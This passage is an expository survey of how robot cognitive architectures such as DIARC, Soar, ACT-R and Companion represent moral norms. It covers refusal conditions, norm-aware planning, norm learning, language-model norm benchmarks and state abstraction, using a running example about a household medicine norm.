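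### A robot made of cooperating programs

DIARC consists of separate programs, called components, which run at the same time and exchange messages. The components can use different methods, such as a grammar for parsing sentences, probabilities for working out which object someone means, and logical rules for deciding what to do. They have no common engine, unlike Soar, where all of an agent's choices go through one decision procedure, and ACT-R, where an agent fires one production at a time.

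Suppose Ben asks the robot, "Could you get me a painkiller?" One component turns the sound into text, and another turns the text into logical statements. Taken literally, Ben's question is about the robot's abilities, but a third component applies rules about polite speech and concludes that he wants a painkiller. A fourth works out which objects and people he is talking about. If the robot accepts the request, the request becomes a goal for the *Goal Manager*, which chooses actions. *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the Goal Manager as DIARC's central executive.

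Each DIARC component lists the actions it makes possible, along with their preconditions and effects. If the program that controls the robot's arm shuts down, grasping disappears from the list. Researchers have connected ICARUS and ACT-R to DIARC on a robot.

This flexibility makes it less obvious where to put a norm. In Soar, a "prohibit" preference applies to any operator, whether it moves an arm or produces a sentence. In DIARC, a norm that only the Goal Manager checks might not affect how the language components phrase a reply, so a designer has to decide which components should check it.

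### When to accept an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

- *Knowledge*: the robot knows how to do it.
- *Capacity*: the robot is physically able to do it.
- *Priority and timing*: the robot can do it now.
- *Social role*: the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
- *Permissibility*: doing it would not violate a norm.

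Few people would object to a robot that refuses for one of the first three reasons. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, uses an imagined example to show why the social conditions matter too. A building contractor asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence.

The program checks the conditions in a slightly different order. Once it has recognised a sentence as an order, it goes through three steps:

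1. It asks the Goal Manager for a way to achieve the goal. If there is none, the robot replies that it does not know how.
2. It tries to prove that the robot should adopt the goal, given its role and its norms. If the proof fails, the robot looks up which fact blocked it and gives that as the reason.
3. It checks whether the Goal Manager's attempt has failed. If so, the robot reports the cause, or just says that it cannot do it.

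If nothing has gone wrong, the robot says "Okay." Physical obstacles come last because the robot may discover them only when it starts to act.

The second step depends on this rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and is not permitted to leave it undone. The obligation comes from a role. A supervisor's wishes oblige the robot, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. Norms grant the permission to leave a goal undone. The published example has only one norm, which applies to any agent when achieving the goal might harm someone.

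This norm releases the robot from its duty to obey, rather than forbidding anything. When someone gives an order, the effect is the same as a prohibition, because the robot adopts the goal only if it has that duty. A modeller could treat Anna's medicine in the same way, by permitting the robot to leave the bottle alone if she has not agreed. The robot would then refuse if Ben told it to take her bottle. But if he asked only for a painkiller, the robot might still take Anna's bottle, much like the robot that took the fence board. The goal would be harmless, and the rule does not cover the steps towards it.

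### "I will catch you"

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the procedure on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot sits down and stands up when told to. When a person tells it to walk forward, it checks its sonar, finds no floor ahead and replies that it cannot walk because there is no support. This refusal comes from the third step, because the robot has accepted the goal and failed to achieve it.

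The robot now believes there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the order, the safety norm blocks the goal in the second step, and the robot objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The rule linking a missing floor to harm allows exceptions, so the robot agrees and walks forward when told again.

The robot applies a norm, gives a reason and accepts an exception in one conversation. However, the only harm at issue is damage to the robot, so the example is moral only in a thin sense. The robot also takes the person at their word. If it accepted exceptions to a rule about medicine this easily, Ben could get Anna's bottle by claiming that she had agreed.

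The programmers also hand-coded the function that explains a refusal by matching the blocked goal to a suitable reason. Briggs and Scheutz say they would prefer a more general mechanism, and they call the demonstrations proofs of concept. Other demonstrations show the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing orders from a person who lacks the necessary role.

### How people react to a refusal

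Briggs and colleagues review experiments in which people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured cans. The participants first saw the robot finish building the red tower. If they told it to knock that tower down, it protested, and if they insisted, it eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests it gave in. When the robot refused, nearly everyone who still had other towers to knock down sent it to one of those instead. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had given all its refusals.

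These results show that a robot's refusal can change what people do. They are not evidence about DIARC's moral reasoning, because hidden experimenters controlled the robot. People may also have felt sorry for the robot without thinking it had a good reason to refuse.

In another experiment, 58 people watched videos of a robot refusing improper requests during a board game. One player asked the robot either to give a hint or to check an absent player's wallet for money. The robot refused with either a polite question, such as whether the player should really be asking, or a blunt rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the polite question too mild for the wallet request.

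A robot therefore needs to know how serious a violation is before it can phrase a refusal well. Malle and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale could provide this, but Briggs and Scheutz's rule only marks goals as unsafe.

A clarifying question can also give people the wrong impression of what a robot is willing to do. If Ben says "bring me her pills" and two women live in the house, the question "Anna's or Clara's?" suggests that the robot is willing to take either woman's pills. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, changed DIARC so that it evaluates every possible meaning of an ambiguous order before replying. Their experiment with human participants indicated that the change eased this concern.

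### No photographs in the washroom

Before 2021, the Goal Manager could avoid actions on a list of forbidden ones, but it avoided them everywhere. Jackson and colleagues made the prohibitions depend on context by adding a program that recognises places and a planner that takes norms into account. They define a moral norm as

C ⇒ op(x)

where C is a context, x is a set of states or actions, and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". The planner turns norms into constraints on every step k of a plan:

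- Forbidden: never C and x together at step k.
- Obligated: never C without x at step k.

Malle and colleagues' objection to writing norms as conditionals matters little here, because the planner uses norms only to rule out plans, and a norm rules out no plans when its context is absent.

In the test, a person tells the robot to "report occupants" in a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom. To report who is there, the robot must first take a picture, and before that it must make a noise to get people's attention. One norm forbids taking pictures in the washroom. There, the order leads to a refusal as follows:

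1. A laser scanner measures the surroundings in three dimensions. The place-recognition program compares the result with places it has learned and outputs the label "washroom".
2. The Goal Manager passes this to the planner as the fact `in(washroom)`, along with the goal and the available actions.
3. The context of the privacy norm now holds, so the planner must exclude any plan that involves taking a picture.
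4. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal and satisfies every constraint. It finds none, because the robot cannot report the occupants without a picture.
5. The planner returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a minimal set of requirements that cannot all be met. The core identifies taking a picture as incompatible with being in the washroom.
6. The Goal Manager can then reject the order, and the language components could use the core to explain why.

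In the other three places, the planner returned the full sequence of noise, picture and report. Looking ahead matters because no norm forbids making a noise in the washroom. A robot that checked only its next action would have disturbed everyone there before finding that it could not continue.

The norm is a rough approximation of privacy. It depends on the robot's location, so it would allow a picture taken from the corridor through an open washroom door. It may also forbid too much. The formula requires that "did take picture" and "in washroom" never both be true. In the planning language that Jackson and colleagues use, a fact normally stays true until an action changes it. Unless something resets "did take picture", the robot could not plan to photograph the laboratory and then enter the washroom. The test would not have revealed this, since the robot planned for one place at a time.

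The researchers left much of the system untested. They played back previously recorded laser scans to avoid gatherings of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. The robot made plans but did not carry them out or put its refusal into words. There was only one norm, so no conflict between norms could arise, and that norm had no exceptions. The paper also gives no error rate for place recognition, although the norm would stop applying if the robot mistook the washroom for a study room.

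### The medicine norm as a constraint on plans

The planner could handle the medicine norm with a constraint like this one, shown in simplified form:

```
always not:
   robot takes medicine
   and medicine belongs to someone else
   and its owner has not agreed
   and no emergency calls for it
```

If Ben asks for a painkiller, the planner excludes every plan in which the robot takes Anna's bottle without her consent. It can still find a plan that uses the shared cupboard. If the modeller has described how asking might lead to consent, it can also find a plan in which the robot asks Anna first. This closes the gap in the 2015 rule, which checked the goal but not the steps for reaching it.

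The modeller has to write the exception into the prohibition itself. Jackson and colleagues' definition includes permissions, but they give constraints only for obligations and prohibitions, so a separate permission to take medicine in an emergency would not cancel the ban. If the modeller forgot the exception and added a duty to give Ben the medicine, no plan could satisfy both norms. The core could identify the conflict, but the planner has no measure of the norms' strength to decide which should override the other.

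The norm meets several of the tests for a norm representation. The planner applies it, a person can read and change it, and the core can cite it when a plan fails. This fits the demand in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) that architectures represent moral principles explicitly so that people can hold the system to account. The constraint does not record who upholds the norm, though, so the robot could tell Ben that the action is forbidden but not that the household forbids it.

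### Learning what a library allows

Jackson and colleagues wrote their norm by hand, though other researchers have inferred similar temporal logic formulas from examples of behaviour. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had already proposed a way for artificial agents to learn which norms people hold in different places. They presented it as a general method, not as part of DIARC.

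They began with two surveys. In the first, 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and typed what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. For each scene, the researchers picked the seven most common answers of each kind. Of these "supposed to" answers, 95% came up in only one of the eight scenes, a figure Malle and colleagues later cited. For "allowed" answers, the share was 84%. In the second survey, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene they saw, half from that scene's own list and half from the lists for other scenes.

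Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as

D<sub>C</sub><sup>[α, β]</sup> A

where D is "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permitted", C is the context and A is the action. The numbers α and β are the belief and plausibility that Companion also uses, here applied to the claim that the norm holds. For example, F<sub>library</sub><sup>[0.9, 1]</sup> yelling means that the agent has strong evidence that yelling is forbidden in a library. An interval from 0 to 1 means that it has no evidence either way.

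The learning algorithm starts from that state of ignorance. Each answer shifts both ends of the interval towards 1 for "yes" and towards 0 for "no". If a new answer has a weight of 0.1, a "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. Later answers count for more when the weight is fixed, unlike under Dempster's rule.

To test the algorithm, the researchers simulated two agents moving from a library into a boardroom, with the survey answers standing in for what they observed. Agent 1 always knew where it was. Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway and counted what it observed there towards both places. They learned only permissions, including these:

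| Action | People who said it was permitted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

Agent 1's intervals all include the share of people who said yes, so the algorithm can distinguish the norms of two places. Agent 2's intervals all miss it, and they are narrower because the agent counted some answers twice. Sarathy and colleagues predicted both effects and suggest that such an agent could compare its beliefs with those of people or other agents. Until it does, it will be more confident but less accurate than Agent 1, which is worrying for a method meant to track uncertainty.

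The intervals also don't measure how much a norm matters. Nearly everyone might agree that whispering is forbidden somewhere and still consider it a trivial offence. An interval's width depends on how many answers Agent 1 has processed, and its position depends on how many of them were "yes". Every action that Agent 1 had answers about has an interval about 0.37 wide, whether people agreed or not.

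In a real library, the robot would observe behaviour, not survey answers. The method lets it treat a quiet person as endorsing a duty to be quiet. This leaves the method open to Malle and colleagues' later objection to learning norms from behaviour alone.

Jackson and colleagues' planner can accept new norms while running, so it could in principle use learned ones. But it treats a norm as either in force or absent, and it takes the place label as certain. Someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough to turn a learned norm's interval into a ban.

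### Norms that decide what an order means

More recently, Scheutz's laboratory has studied whether large language models could supply this knowledge. In the earlier work on refusals, norms determine whether a robot obeys an order. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) examines how norms help people understand the order. Someone who asks for a mug while serving drinks probably wants a clean one, but someone washing up probably means a dirty one. Similarly, if Ben asks for "the pills" and there are two bottles on the table, a robot that knows the medicine norm might bring him his own, so it would not need to refuse.

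Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 short scenes involving norms about cleanliness, hazards, decorative objects and things that someone is using. They asked 210 people which object the speaker meant, and kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object came first or tied for first. They varied the details to generate 9,000 test cases, each with a matching description in formal logic.

Even the strongest language models tested had trouble identifying and applying the norms consistently, especially when a norm was implicit or conflicted with another. The models sometimes gave different answers for nearly identical scenes. This would be a serious problem for a robot that relied on a model for its norms, because slightly different wording could change whose bottle it picked up.

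The inconsistency is stronger evidence against the models than their disagreement with the expected answers, because people disagreed with those answers too. Even in the scenes that the researchers kept, the share of responses that picked only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. It was lowest in library scenes where the robot could attend to either books or dirty things on the floor. The researchers also did not check the 9,000 generated cases with people, so a model could lose points for an answer that many people would have given.

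## What the attempts share, and why Soar and ACT-R have no norm representation

None of the systems described so far shows all five elements of moral competence, and most show only one or two in a limited form. In the table below, "yes" means a running program did something of this kind, and "partly" means it followed a script or handled only one type of choice.

| System | Norms | Vocabulary | Judgment | Action | Communication |
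|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar, home-service robot | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| ACT-R, InfoRob | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Clarion, dilemma model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| LIDA, care robot | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| ARCADIA, two-key task | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Companion, MoralDM | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Companion, norm frames | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
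| DIARC, refusals and planner | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

The systems also differ in how they hold a norm and in what their builders counted as a test.

| System | How it holds a norm | How its builders tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | Utilities and priorities among actions | Checked that it chose the action with the highest utility |
| ACT-R | Topics to argue about | Questionnaire with 63 participants |
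| Clarion | Drives such as fairness | Compared ratings and response times with human data |
| LIDA | Simple constraints on behaviour | Ran a simulation |
| ARCADIA | Moral labels on two keys | Checked that it delivered the right key |
| MoralDM | Sacred values and solved cases | Compared its choices with majority answers |
| Norm frames | Records of behaviour, context, status and prevalence | Test sentences, reversed norms and constructed dialogues |
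| DIARC | Logical rules about goals, or constraints on plans | Robot demonstrations and recorded laser scans |

ICARUS is not in the tables because Iba and Langley used it mainly to argue that morality needs no special mechanisms, an argument discussed below.

People use the same norm to guide their own actions and to judge other people's. Because of Anna's rule about her medicine, Ben doesn't take it, and he can criticise a guest who does. Clarion's model and MoralDM judge what people in a story should do without having to act themselves, while the Soar, LIDA and ARCADIA agents act but cannot judge anyone else. Only Companion's norm frames have been used for both purposes, but in separate experiments. Companion and DIARC can mark an action as obligatory or forbidden, but no system in the tables blames, excuses or forgives anyone.

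The systems cannot be ranked by their results, because each team chose its own task and usually decided for itself what counted as a right answer.

### The Delft review

Hajdas reached a similar conclusion in his 2025 review of nine systems, which was his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Six of the nine are in the tables above. The other three are:

- *eBICA*, an architecture built around emotions, whose agents choose whether to hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another, while "moral schemas" restrain their emotional impulses.
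- *MONE*, a model of the brain areas involved in moral emotion, which learns to stop eating apples that belong to someone else.
- *Cogent*, a platform for building agents, whose developers used it to make one deontological agent and one utilitarian one, and to model dilemmas such as a drone strike that could kill civilians.

Three of the nine studies, using Clarion, eBICA and MONE, try to explain human morality. The other six try to build agents that behave well. Of those six, only InfoRob had a dedicated validation study, and four had no formal validation. The nine studies had no common benchmark for comparing their systems. Only MONE changed its moral outlook with experience, while most of the others had a fixed moral theory written in.

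Hajdas also found that none of the researchers set out mainly to assess an architecture. They started with a moral behaviour or question and then picked an architecture that seemed to suit it. Many of the resulting agents do no better than existing software without a cognitive architecture. He concludes that cognitive architectures are "conditionally suitable" for modelling moral reasoning, largely because their workings are easy to inspect.

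The thesis is a useful survey, but it calls for some caution. One student did the work in ten weeks, using an AI tool to help find relevant passages, and he did not verify the original researchers' claims. He reports 64 participants for InfoRob, but the original paper reports 63. He also meant to exclude systems that use neural networks, but he included MONE, which is a neural model, and Clarion, whose bottom level consists of neural networks.

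His most striking finding is that no architecture appears twice, but this partly reflects his choice of studies. He searched by name only for ACT-R, Soar and LIDA, and his nine studies include no work on ICARUS or Companion. Researchers have based several moral projects on each of Soar, DIARC and Companion. The field is therefore less scattered than he suggests, although most of the follow-up work on each architecture comes from one group.

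### Does Scheutz's claim still hold?

Scheutz claimed in 2017 that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence, by which he meant the ability to judge situations by principles such as norms and values, and to make morally sound decisions. Nirenburg and Clark explain in *Guest Editors' Note*, their introduction to the same journal issue, that his article also discusses how to build legal theories, philosophical ethics and human-level moral competence into the architectures.

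Two earlier systems make the claim look too strong. MoralDM had judged dilemmas by sacred values since 2008, and in 2015 Scheutz's own laboratory presented a DIARC robot that refused an order because of a norm. Scheutz could reply that neither system had both abilities in his definition, since MoralDM never had to act on its judgments and the DIARC robot's only norm mostly protected the robot itself. He could also reply that researchers had added the moral parts for those projects, so the architectures themselves were no more competent than before.

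Both replies are weaker now, because the planners in Companion and DIARC can work with new norms that someone supplies, which gives both architectures at least rudimentary competence in acting on norms. It is harder to establish whether their decisions are morally sound, because their builders chose the norms and decided which results were correct. The claim still holds for Soar and ACT-R, because neither architecture has a component for norms, although people have built moral agents with both.

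### What norm competence requires

Malle and colleagues list six requirements for an agent that represents and uses norms as people do. They do not discuss Soar or ACT-R, so the assessments below are inferences from how the two architectures work.

| Requirement | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations create goals, prohibitions stop them and permissions let them continue | Partly: "require" and "prohibit" affect choices, but there is no equivalent for permissions | No: the modeller has to write these effects as rules |
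| The context activates the relevant norms | Partly: rules fire when their conditions match, but the modeller must supply the conditions | Partly: items in the goal make related norms easier to retrieve, but a rule must request them |
| The agent estimates how many people comply | No | No |
| Each norm has a strength of demand | No | No |
| The stronger demand prevails in a conflict | No: Soar can detect a conflict but cannot weigh the demands | No: the rule with the higher utility usually wins |
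| Norms form a network | No: the modeller has to link them | Partly: associations could link norms that apply together |

The first requirement is difficult to meet efficiently. Malle and colleagues warn that if an agent compared every step of every possible plan with every norm it knows, the number of comparisons could quickly become unmanageable. They suggest that the agent start with its obligations in the present context, which are usually few. If it is about to pursue a goal that is not among them, it can ask for clarification.

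The numbers that guide behaviour in ACT-R and Soar reflect the agent's own experience, not what a community wants. Malle and colleagues would have the agent estimate the strength of a demand from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they state the norm and how severely they react to violations. Suppose a robot sees Anna shout at Ben for taking a tablet. On their account, the robot should conclude that she strongly demands that people not take it. In ACT-R, her shouting would change the utility of the robot's own rules only if the modeller turned it into a reward for the robot, even though the robot had done nothing wrong.

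ACT-R comes closest to meeting the requirement for a network. When Malle and colleagues asked people to name the norms for a scene such as a library, the answers formed clusters, and people tended to mention the most widely shared norms first. The researchers suggest a network in which the link between two norms represents the probability that both become active in the same context. The associations in ACT-R measure something similar, but ACT-R would treat a link between two norms the same way as a link between any other concepts, such as bread and butter.

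An agent also has to learn norms, and Malle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence:

- *Instructions.* Someone states the norm or puts up a sign, although people do this less often than one might expect.
- *Behaviour.* Most people act in the same way.
- *Consequences.* People do something that costs them effort or benefits others.
- *Reactions.* Someone approves or disapproves.

Soar agents can learn from instructions, as Rosie does, and both architectures can learn from reactions if a modeller converts them into rewards. Consequences are harder to learn from. If Ben has a headache but walks past Anna's bottle to the shared cupboard down the hall, his extra effort suggests that a norm is stopping him from using hers. To notice this, the robot would have to infer what Ben wants, what he could have done and what he gave up. Neither architecture has a built-in way to make these inferences,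 and Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing norm-learning algorithm could use such evidence.

Reactions are also rare where people behave well, since nobody praises Ben for leaving the bottle alone. A robot in a considerate household might learn very little from watching. Malle and colleagues recommend giving it a starting set of norms that it can update from all four kinds of evidence. A Soar or ACT-R modeller could supply such a set, but would have to design a format for storing it and rules for updating it.

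### Why the gap exists

Four explanations for the gap are plausible. Each starts from a documented fact about the architectures or the field, but the causal link to the gap is an inference.

Soar and ACT-R may lack a norm representation because their developers fitted the designs to what individuals do alone. ACT-R's users have mostly modelled laboratory tasks such as remembering lists and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and Soar began as a theory of problem solving. Such tasks rarely require knowing what a community demands, so data from them would give a designer little reason to add norms. However, Soar's simulated fighter pilots flew in pairs, coordinated by radio and took instructions from controllers. Their programmers handled this teamwork within the existing architecture, so social tasks alone were not enough to make developers add a norm component.

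Soar and ACT-R may also lack a norm representation because of what drives their agents to act. In Soar, a prohibition is relative to the agent's own goal, and in ACT-R, the choice between matching rules depends on past rewards. Other people's demands can affect either agent only after someone has translated them into goals, rules or rewards. Because this translation was always possible, the designers may have seen no need for another source of action.

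A third possibility is that designers regarded norms as knowledge to load into an architecture, like the rules of chess. Hajdas found this practice in most of the systems he reviewed, which had hard-coded moral theories. This is probably the best of the four explanations, because it also accounts for the pilots. If designers can write a norm as a rule, even a very social application gives them no reason to change the architecture.

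Finally, there is no shared benchmark. Hajdas argues that this slows progress by making it hard to see which approaches work best. It may also have reduced the pressure to change Soar and ACT-R, since repeated failures on a common test would have exposed the gap. But the benchmark could also be missing because too few people work on moral agents to develop one.

### Patching a decision rule

The absence of norms from an architecture does not matter if norms are only knowledge to be loaded. Scheutz argued in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2014) that small additions to a robot's decision-making would not be enough. He begins with the rule "in situation S, do A" and shows that each attempt to fix it creates another problem. Here S could be Ben's headache and A taking Anna's bottle.

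1. *Ban the action.* The designer makes a list of impermissible actions, ImpAct, and changes the rule to "in S, do A if A ∉ ImpAct". The robot now leaves the bottle alone, but it may do nothing at all, which is sometimes wrong too.
2. *Ban inaction.* The designer adds "no action" to the list, so the robot has to do something else. But that action might also be impermissible.
3. *Choose only among permitted actions.* The robot forms the set PermAct<sub>S</sub> = {A | A is applicable in S and A ∉ ImpAct} and picks the best action in it. If every option is on the banned list, this set is empty. The robot then does nothing, although inaction is banned as well.
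4. *Fall back on utility.* When nothing is permitted, the robot picks the action with the highest utility. If the utilities reflect only its ordinary aims, it may commit the most serious wrong because that is the quickest option. Scheutz adds that some rights, such as the right to life, should hold whatever the utilities are.
5. *Include moral costs in the utility.* The designer adds the harm that each action would do to the calculation.

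Scheutz raises several problems with the last step. The robot may not know how much harm an action would cause, and finding out may itself be dangerous. In his example, a military vehicle is carrying wounded people when other soldiers call for rescue from behind enemy lines. A detour to see how strong the enemy is would endanger the passengers. The calculation may also take too long.

Practical costs cause another difficulty. Suppose a robot finds a badly injured person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. It may carry them if that uses little energy but wait if it uses a lot, even though the person's need is the same. The designer would have to make energy count for less when a life is at stake, which is the kind of adjustment the moral costs were supposed to provide.

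Even perfect calculations would not settle cases where people disagree about what is right. Scheutz imagines a self-driving car approaching a boy who has run into the road after a ball. The car cannot brake in time, and if it swerves, it will hit an occupied parked car. He thinks people deal with such dilemmas by reasoning about explicit obligations, norms and values, probably with help from emotions such as empathy. He concludes that robots need explicit representations of norms too.

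The first four steps are a good argument against relying on a list of banned actions. A Soar agent gets stuck in much the same way when every action available to it is prohibited. The argument against moral costs is weaker. A designer could rank the costs instead of adding them up, so that energy matters only when two options are morally equal. The robot would then carry the injured person, although it might also drain its battery to spare someone a trivial inconvenience. Missing information and lack of time are problems for any agent. A car with explicit norms would still have to find out, within a second or so, whether anyone was in the parked car.

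Scheutz himself later combined norms with penalties, in an algorithm he and Daniel Kasenberg published in 2018. It tries to obey as many norms as possible and, when they conflict, minimises the total penalty for breaking them. Malle and colleagues describe the penalty as larger for stronger norms and longer violations. This resembles the moral utility function in step 5, except that each penalty belongs to a norm the agent can identify, so a robot using the algorithm could tell Anna which norm it had broken and which one had taken priority. The strongest argument for explicit norms is therefore that they help an agent explain and revise its choices. Scheutz's sequence does not show that an agent without them must choose badly.

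### Could a norm be just another goal?

Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, is more optimistic about general mechanisms. He defines three abilities:

- *Explainable agency*: the agent can give the reasons for its activities when asked.
- *Normative agency*: the agent follows the norms of its society as far as possible.
- *Justified agency*: the agent follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

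Langley's main example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, then explains that saving the friend's life mattered more than the traffic laws. Langley hypothesises that any system with explainable and normative agency will be able to give such justifications without further structures or processes.

The hypothesis depends on treating norms as a kind of goal. Planning programs can already use goals about what happens during a plan, as well as about its final result. A prohibition could be a goal about what happens during the plan, such as never holding someone else's medicine without consent except in an emergency. The mechanism that records and explains the agent's other goals would then work for norms too.

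This claim is narrower than Iba and Langley's view that moral thinking is just everyday cognition. Langley expects that researchers will have to extend existing designs to handle norms that conflict or vary in importance with the context, and to represent circumstances that make a violation more acceptable but no less serious. He accepts that norms may differ enough from ordinary goals to need their own extensions to the architecture.

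DIARC's planner supports part of his case by showing that general planning methods can handle norms. Norms and goals differ, though, in when they lapse. A robot may give up a goal because it no longer wants the result, but losing interest in protecting Anna's medicine would not release it from the household's demand. If the household dropped the rule, the robot should stop following it even if its own aims had not changed. A modeller could handle both cases by recording who demands the goal and when it lapses, but the result would be a norm representation, whatever the modeller called it.

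Other designers have made obligation a basic part of the agent. Many software agents follow the *belief-desire-intention* model, in which an agent reasons from its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has committed to. BOID, which Broersen and colleagues proposed in 2001, adds obligations as a fourth component. Obligations and desires both suggest goals, and the agent's priorities between them determine which goals it adopts. A BOID robot would store its wish to relieve Ben's headache separately from its obligation to leave Anna's medicine alone, so it could distinguish the two without the extra labels that a modeller would have to add in Soar or ACT-R.

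BOID is weak evidence that an architecture needs this component. Research on it has been mostly formal, and by the mid-2010s nobody had built a separate implementation. BOID represents norms only as obligations, and the designer has to supply them all at the start.

NoA, an architecture Kollingbaum and Norman presented in 2003, goes further. It represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions, each with conditions that turn it on and off, and checks the active norms when choosing a plan. Kollingbaum implemented it and tried it on simple tasks such as moving boxes. His work shows that an agent with built-in norms can run, but not that it has any advantage over a Soar agent whose programmer stored the same norms as well-labelled facts.

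### A test that could separate the two views

Langley suggests testing his hypothesis with a *lesion study*, in which researchers compare how a system behaves with and without some of its parts. They would add two extensions to an existing architecture, one for explaining its actions and one for following norms. After testing each extension separately, they would combine them and see whether the agent could justify its actions in terms of norms. He proposes using a simulation of disaster rescue or a driving simulator, where agents would face traffic laws, informal customs and other road users.

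If the combined agent succeeded, it would support his hypothesis but would not settle the dispute with Scheutz, because the extension for following norms might contain the explicit norm representations that Scheutz says are necessary.

A more direct test would compare two Soar agents given the same information about a household. The *goal agent* would store everything as ordinary goals, facts and rules. The *norm agent* would also have general rules for using norms and a fixed format for recording each norm's deontic status, context, exceptions, community and strength of demand.

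Production rules can in principle compute anything, so a programmer with enough time could make the goal agent pass any test whose cases were known in advance. The testers would therefore have to use norms and situations that neither programmer had seen, and count the new rules each agent needed. They could ask each agent to fetch a painkiller, judge what Ben did and explain its answer, then tell it that the household had changed the emergency exception and repeat the questions.

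If the goal agent did as well as the norm agent with about as little extra programming, that would support the view that general mechanisms are enough. If it needed separate new rules for following, judging and explaining each norm, while the norm agent needed only one new record, that would support Scheutz's view. The testers could also remove the norm format from the norm agent to check whether any advantage came from that format.

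To keep up, the goal agent's programmer might have to invent a general format for norms and write rules to process it. Both sides would then be partly right, because the agent would need a norm representation but Soar's existing machinery could support one. The remaining question would be the practical one of whether Soar should include that format or leave every modeller to rebuild it.

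## What a description of a situation must contain for norms to apply

A norm can depend only on facts in the agent's description of a situation, whether or not the architecture has a built-in format for norms. Every usable description leaves out most of the world. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have worked out precisely which facts an agent can leave out. Their usual standard is whether a fact affects the agent's rewards, which can discard facts that norms depend on.

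### Five ways to merge situations

These researchers usually describe the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. A *state abstraction* is a function

φ: S → S̄

that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s), usually in a much smaller set S̄. If φ(s<sub>1</sub>) = φ(s<sub>2</sub>), the agent treats the two states as one.

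Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five kinds. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each kind preserves:

| Kind | Two merged states must agree on | Does planning over the abstract states find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| φ<sub>model</sub> | The reward for each action, and the chance of reaching each abstract state | Yes |
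| φ<sub>Qπ</sub> | The long-run value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| φ<sub>Q*</sub> | The long-run value of each action under the best policy | Yes |
| φ<sub>a*</sub> | The best action and its value | Yes |
| φ<sub>π*</sub> | The best action | Not always |

A policy is a choice of action for every state. Each kind of abstraction permits at least as much merging of states as the one above it. In Walsh and colleagues' small grid-world example, φ<sub>π*</sub> kept only the agent's horizontal position, which was not enough to plan the best route.

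The strictest kind, φ<sub>model</sub>, has two conditions, which Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, write out. For every action a and every abstract state x:

R(s<sub>1</sub>, a) = R(s<sub>2</sub>, a)

Σ<sub>s′∈x</sub> T(s′ | s<sub>1</sub>, a) = Σ<sub>s′∈x</sub> T(s′ | s<sub>2</sub>, a)

The second condition compares the total chance of reaching any state in x, so the two states may lead to different detailed states as long as those states have also been merged.

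### How ownership disappears

Suppose Ben has a headache and a bottle of painkillers is on the table. In state s<sub>1</sub> the bottle is Anna's, and she has not agreed to share it. In state s<sub>2</sub> it is Ben's. The robot can bring the bottle, which takes one minute, or go to the shared cupboard, which takes four. The robot gains 10 points for relieving Ben's headache and loses 1 point for each minute it takes. Nothing that happens afterwards changes its score.

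In both states, taking the bottle is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and going to the cupboard is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Both actions end with Ben relieved. The two conditions hold, so φ<sub>model</sub> and the four more permissive kinds of abstraction can all merge s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> into one abstract state x.

In Malle and colleagues' notation, where 0 means prohibited and 0.5 merely permitted, the medicine norm requires D(take, s<sub>1</sub>) = 0 and D(take, s<sub>2</sub>) = 0.5. But a rule about abstract states can give only one value for D(take, x). If it is 0, the robot may not bring Ben his own painkillers. If it is 0.5, the robot may take Anna's. More generally, an agent can state a norm over abstract states only if, for every action a,

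φ(s) = φ(s′) implies D(a, s) = D(a, s′)

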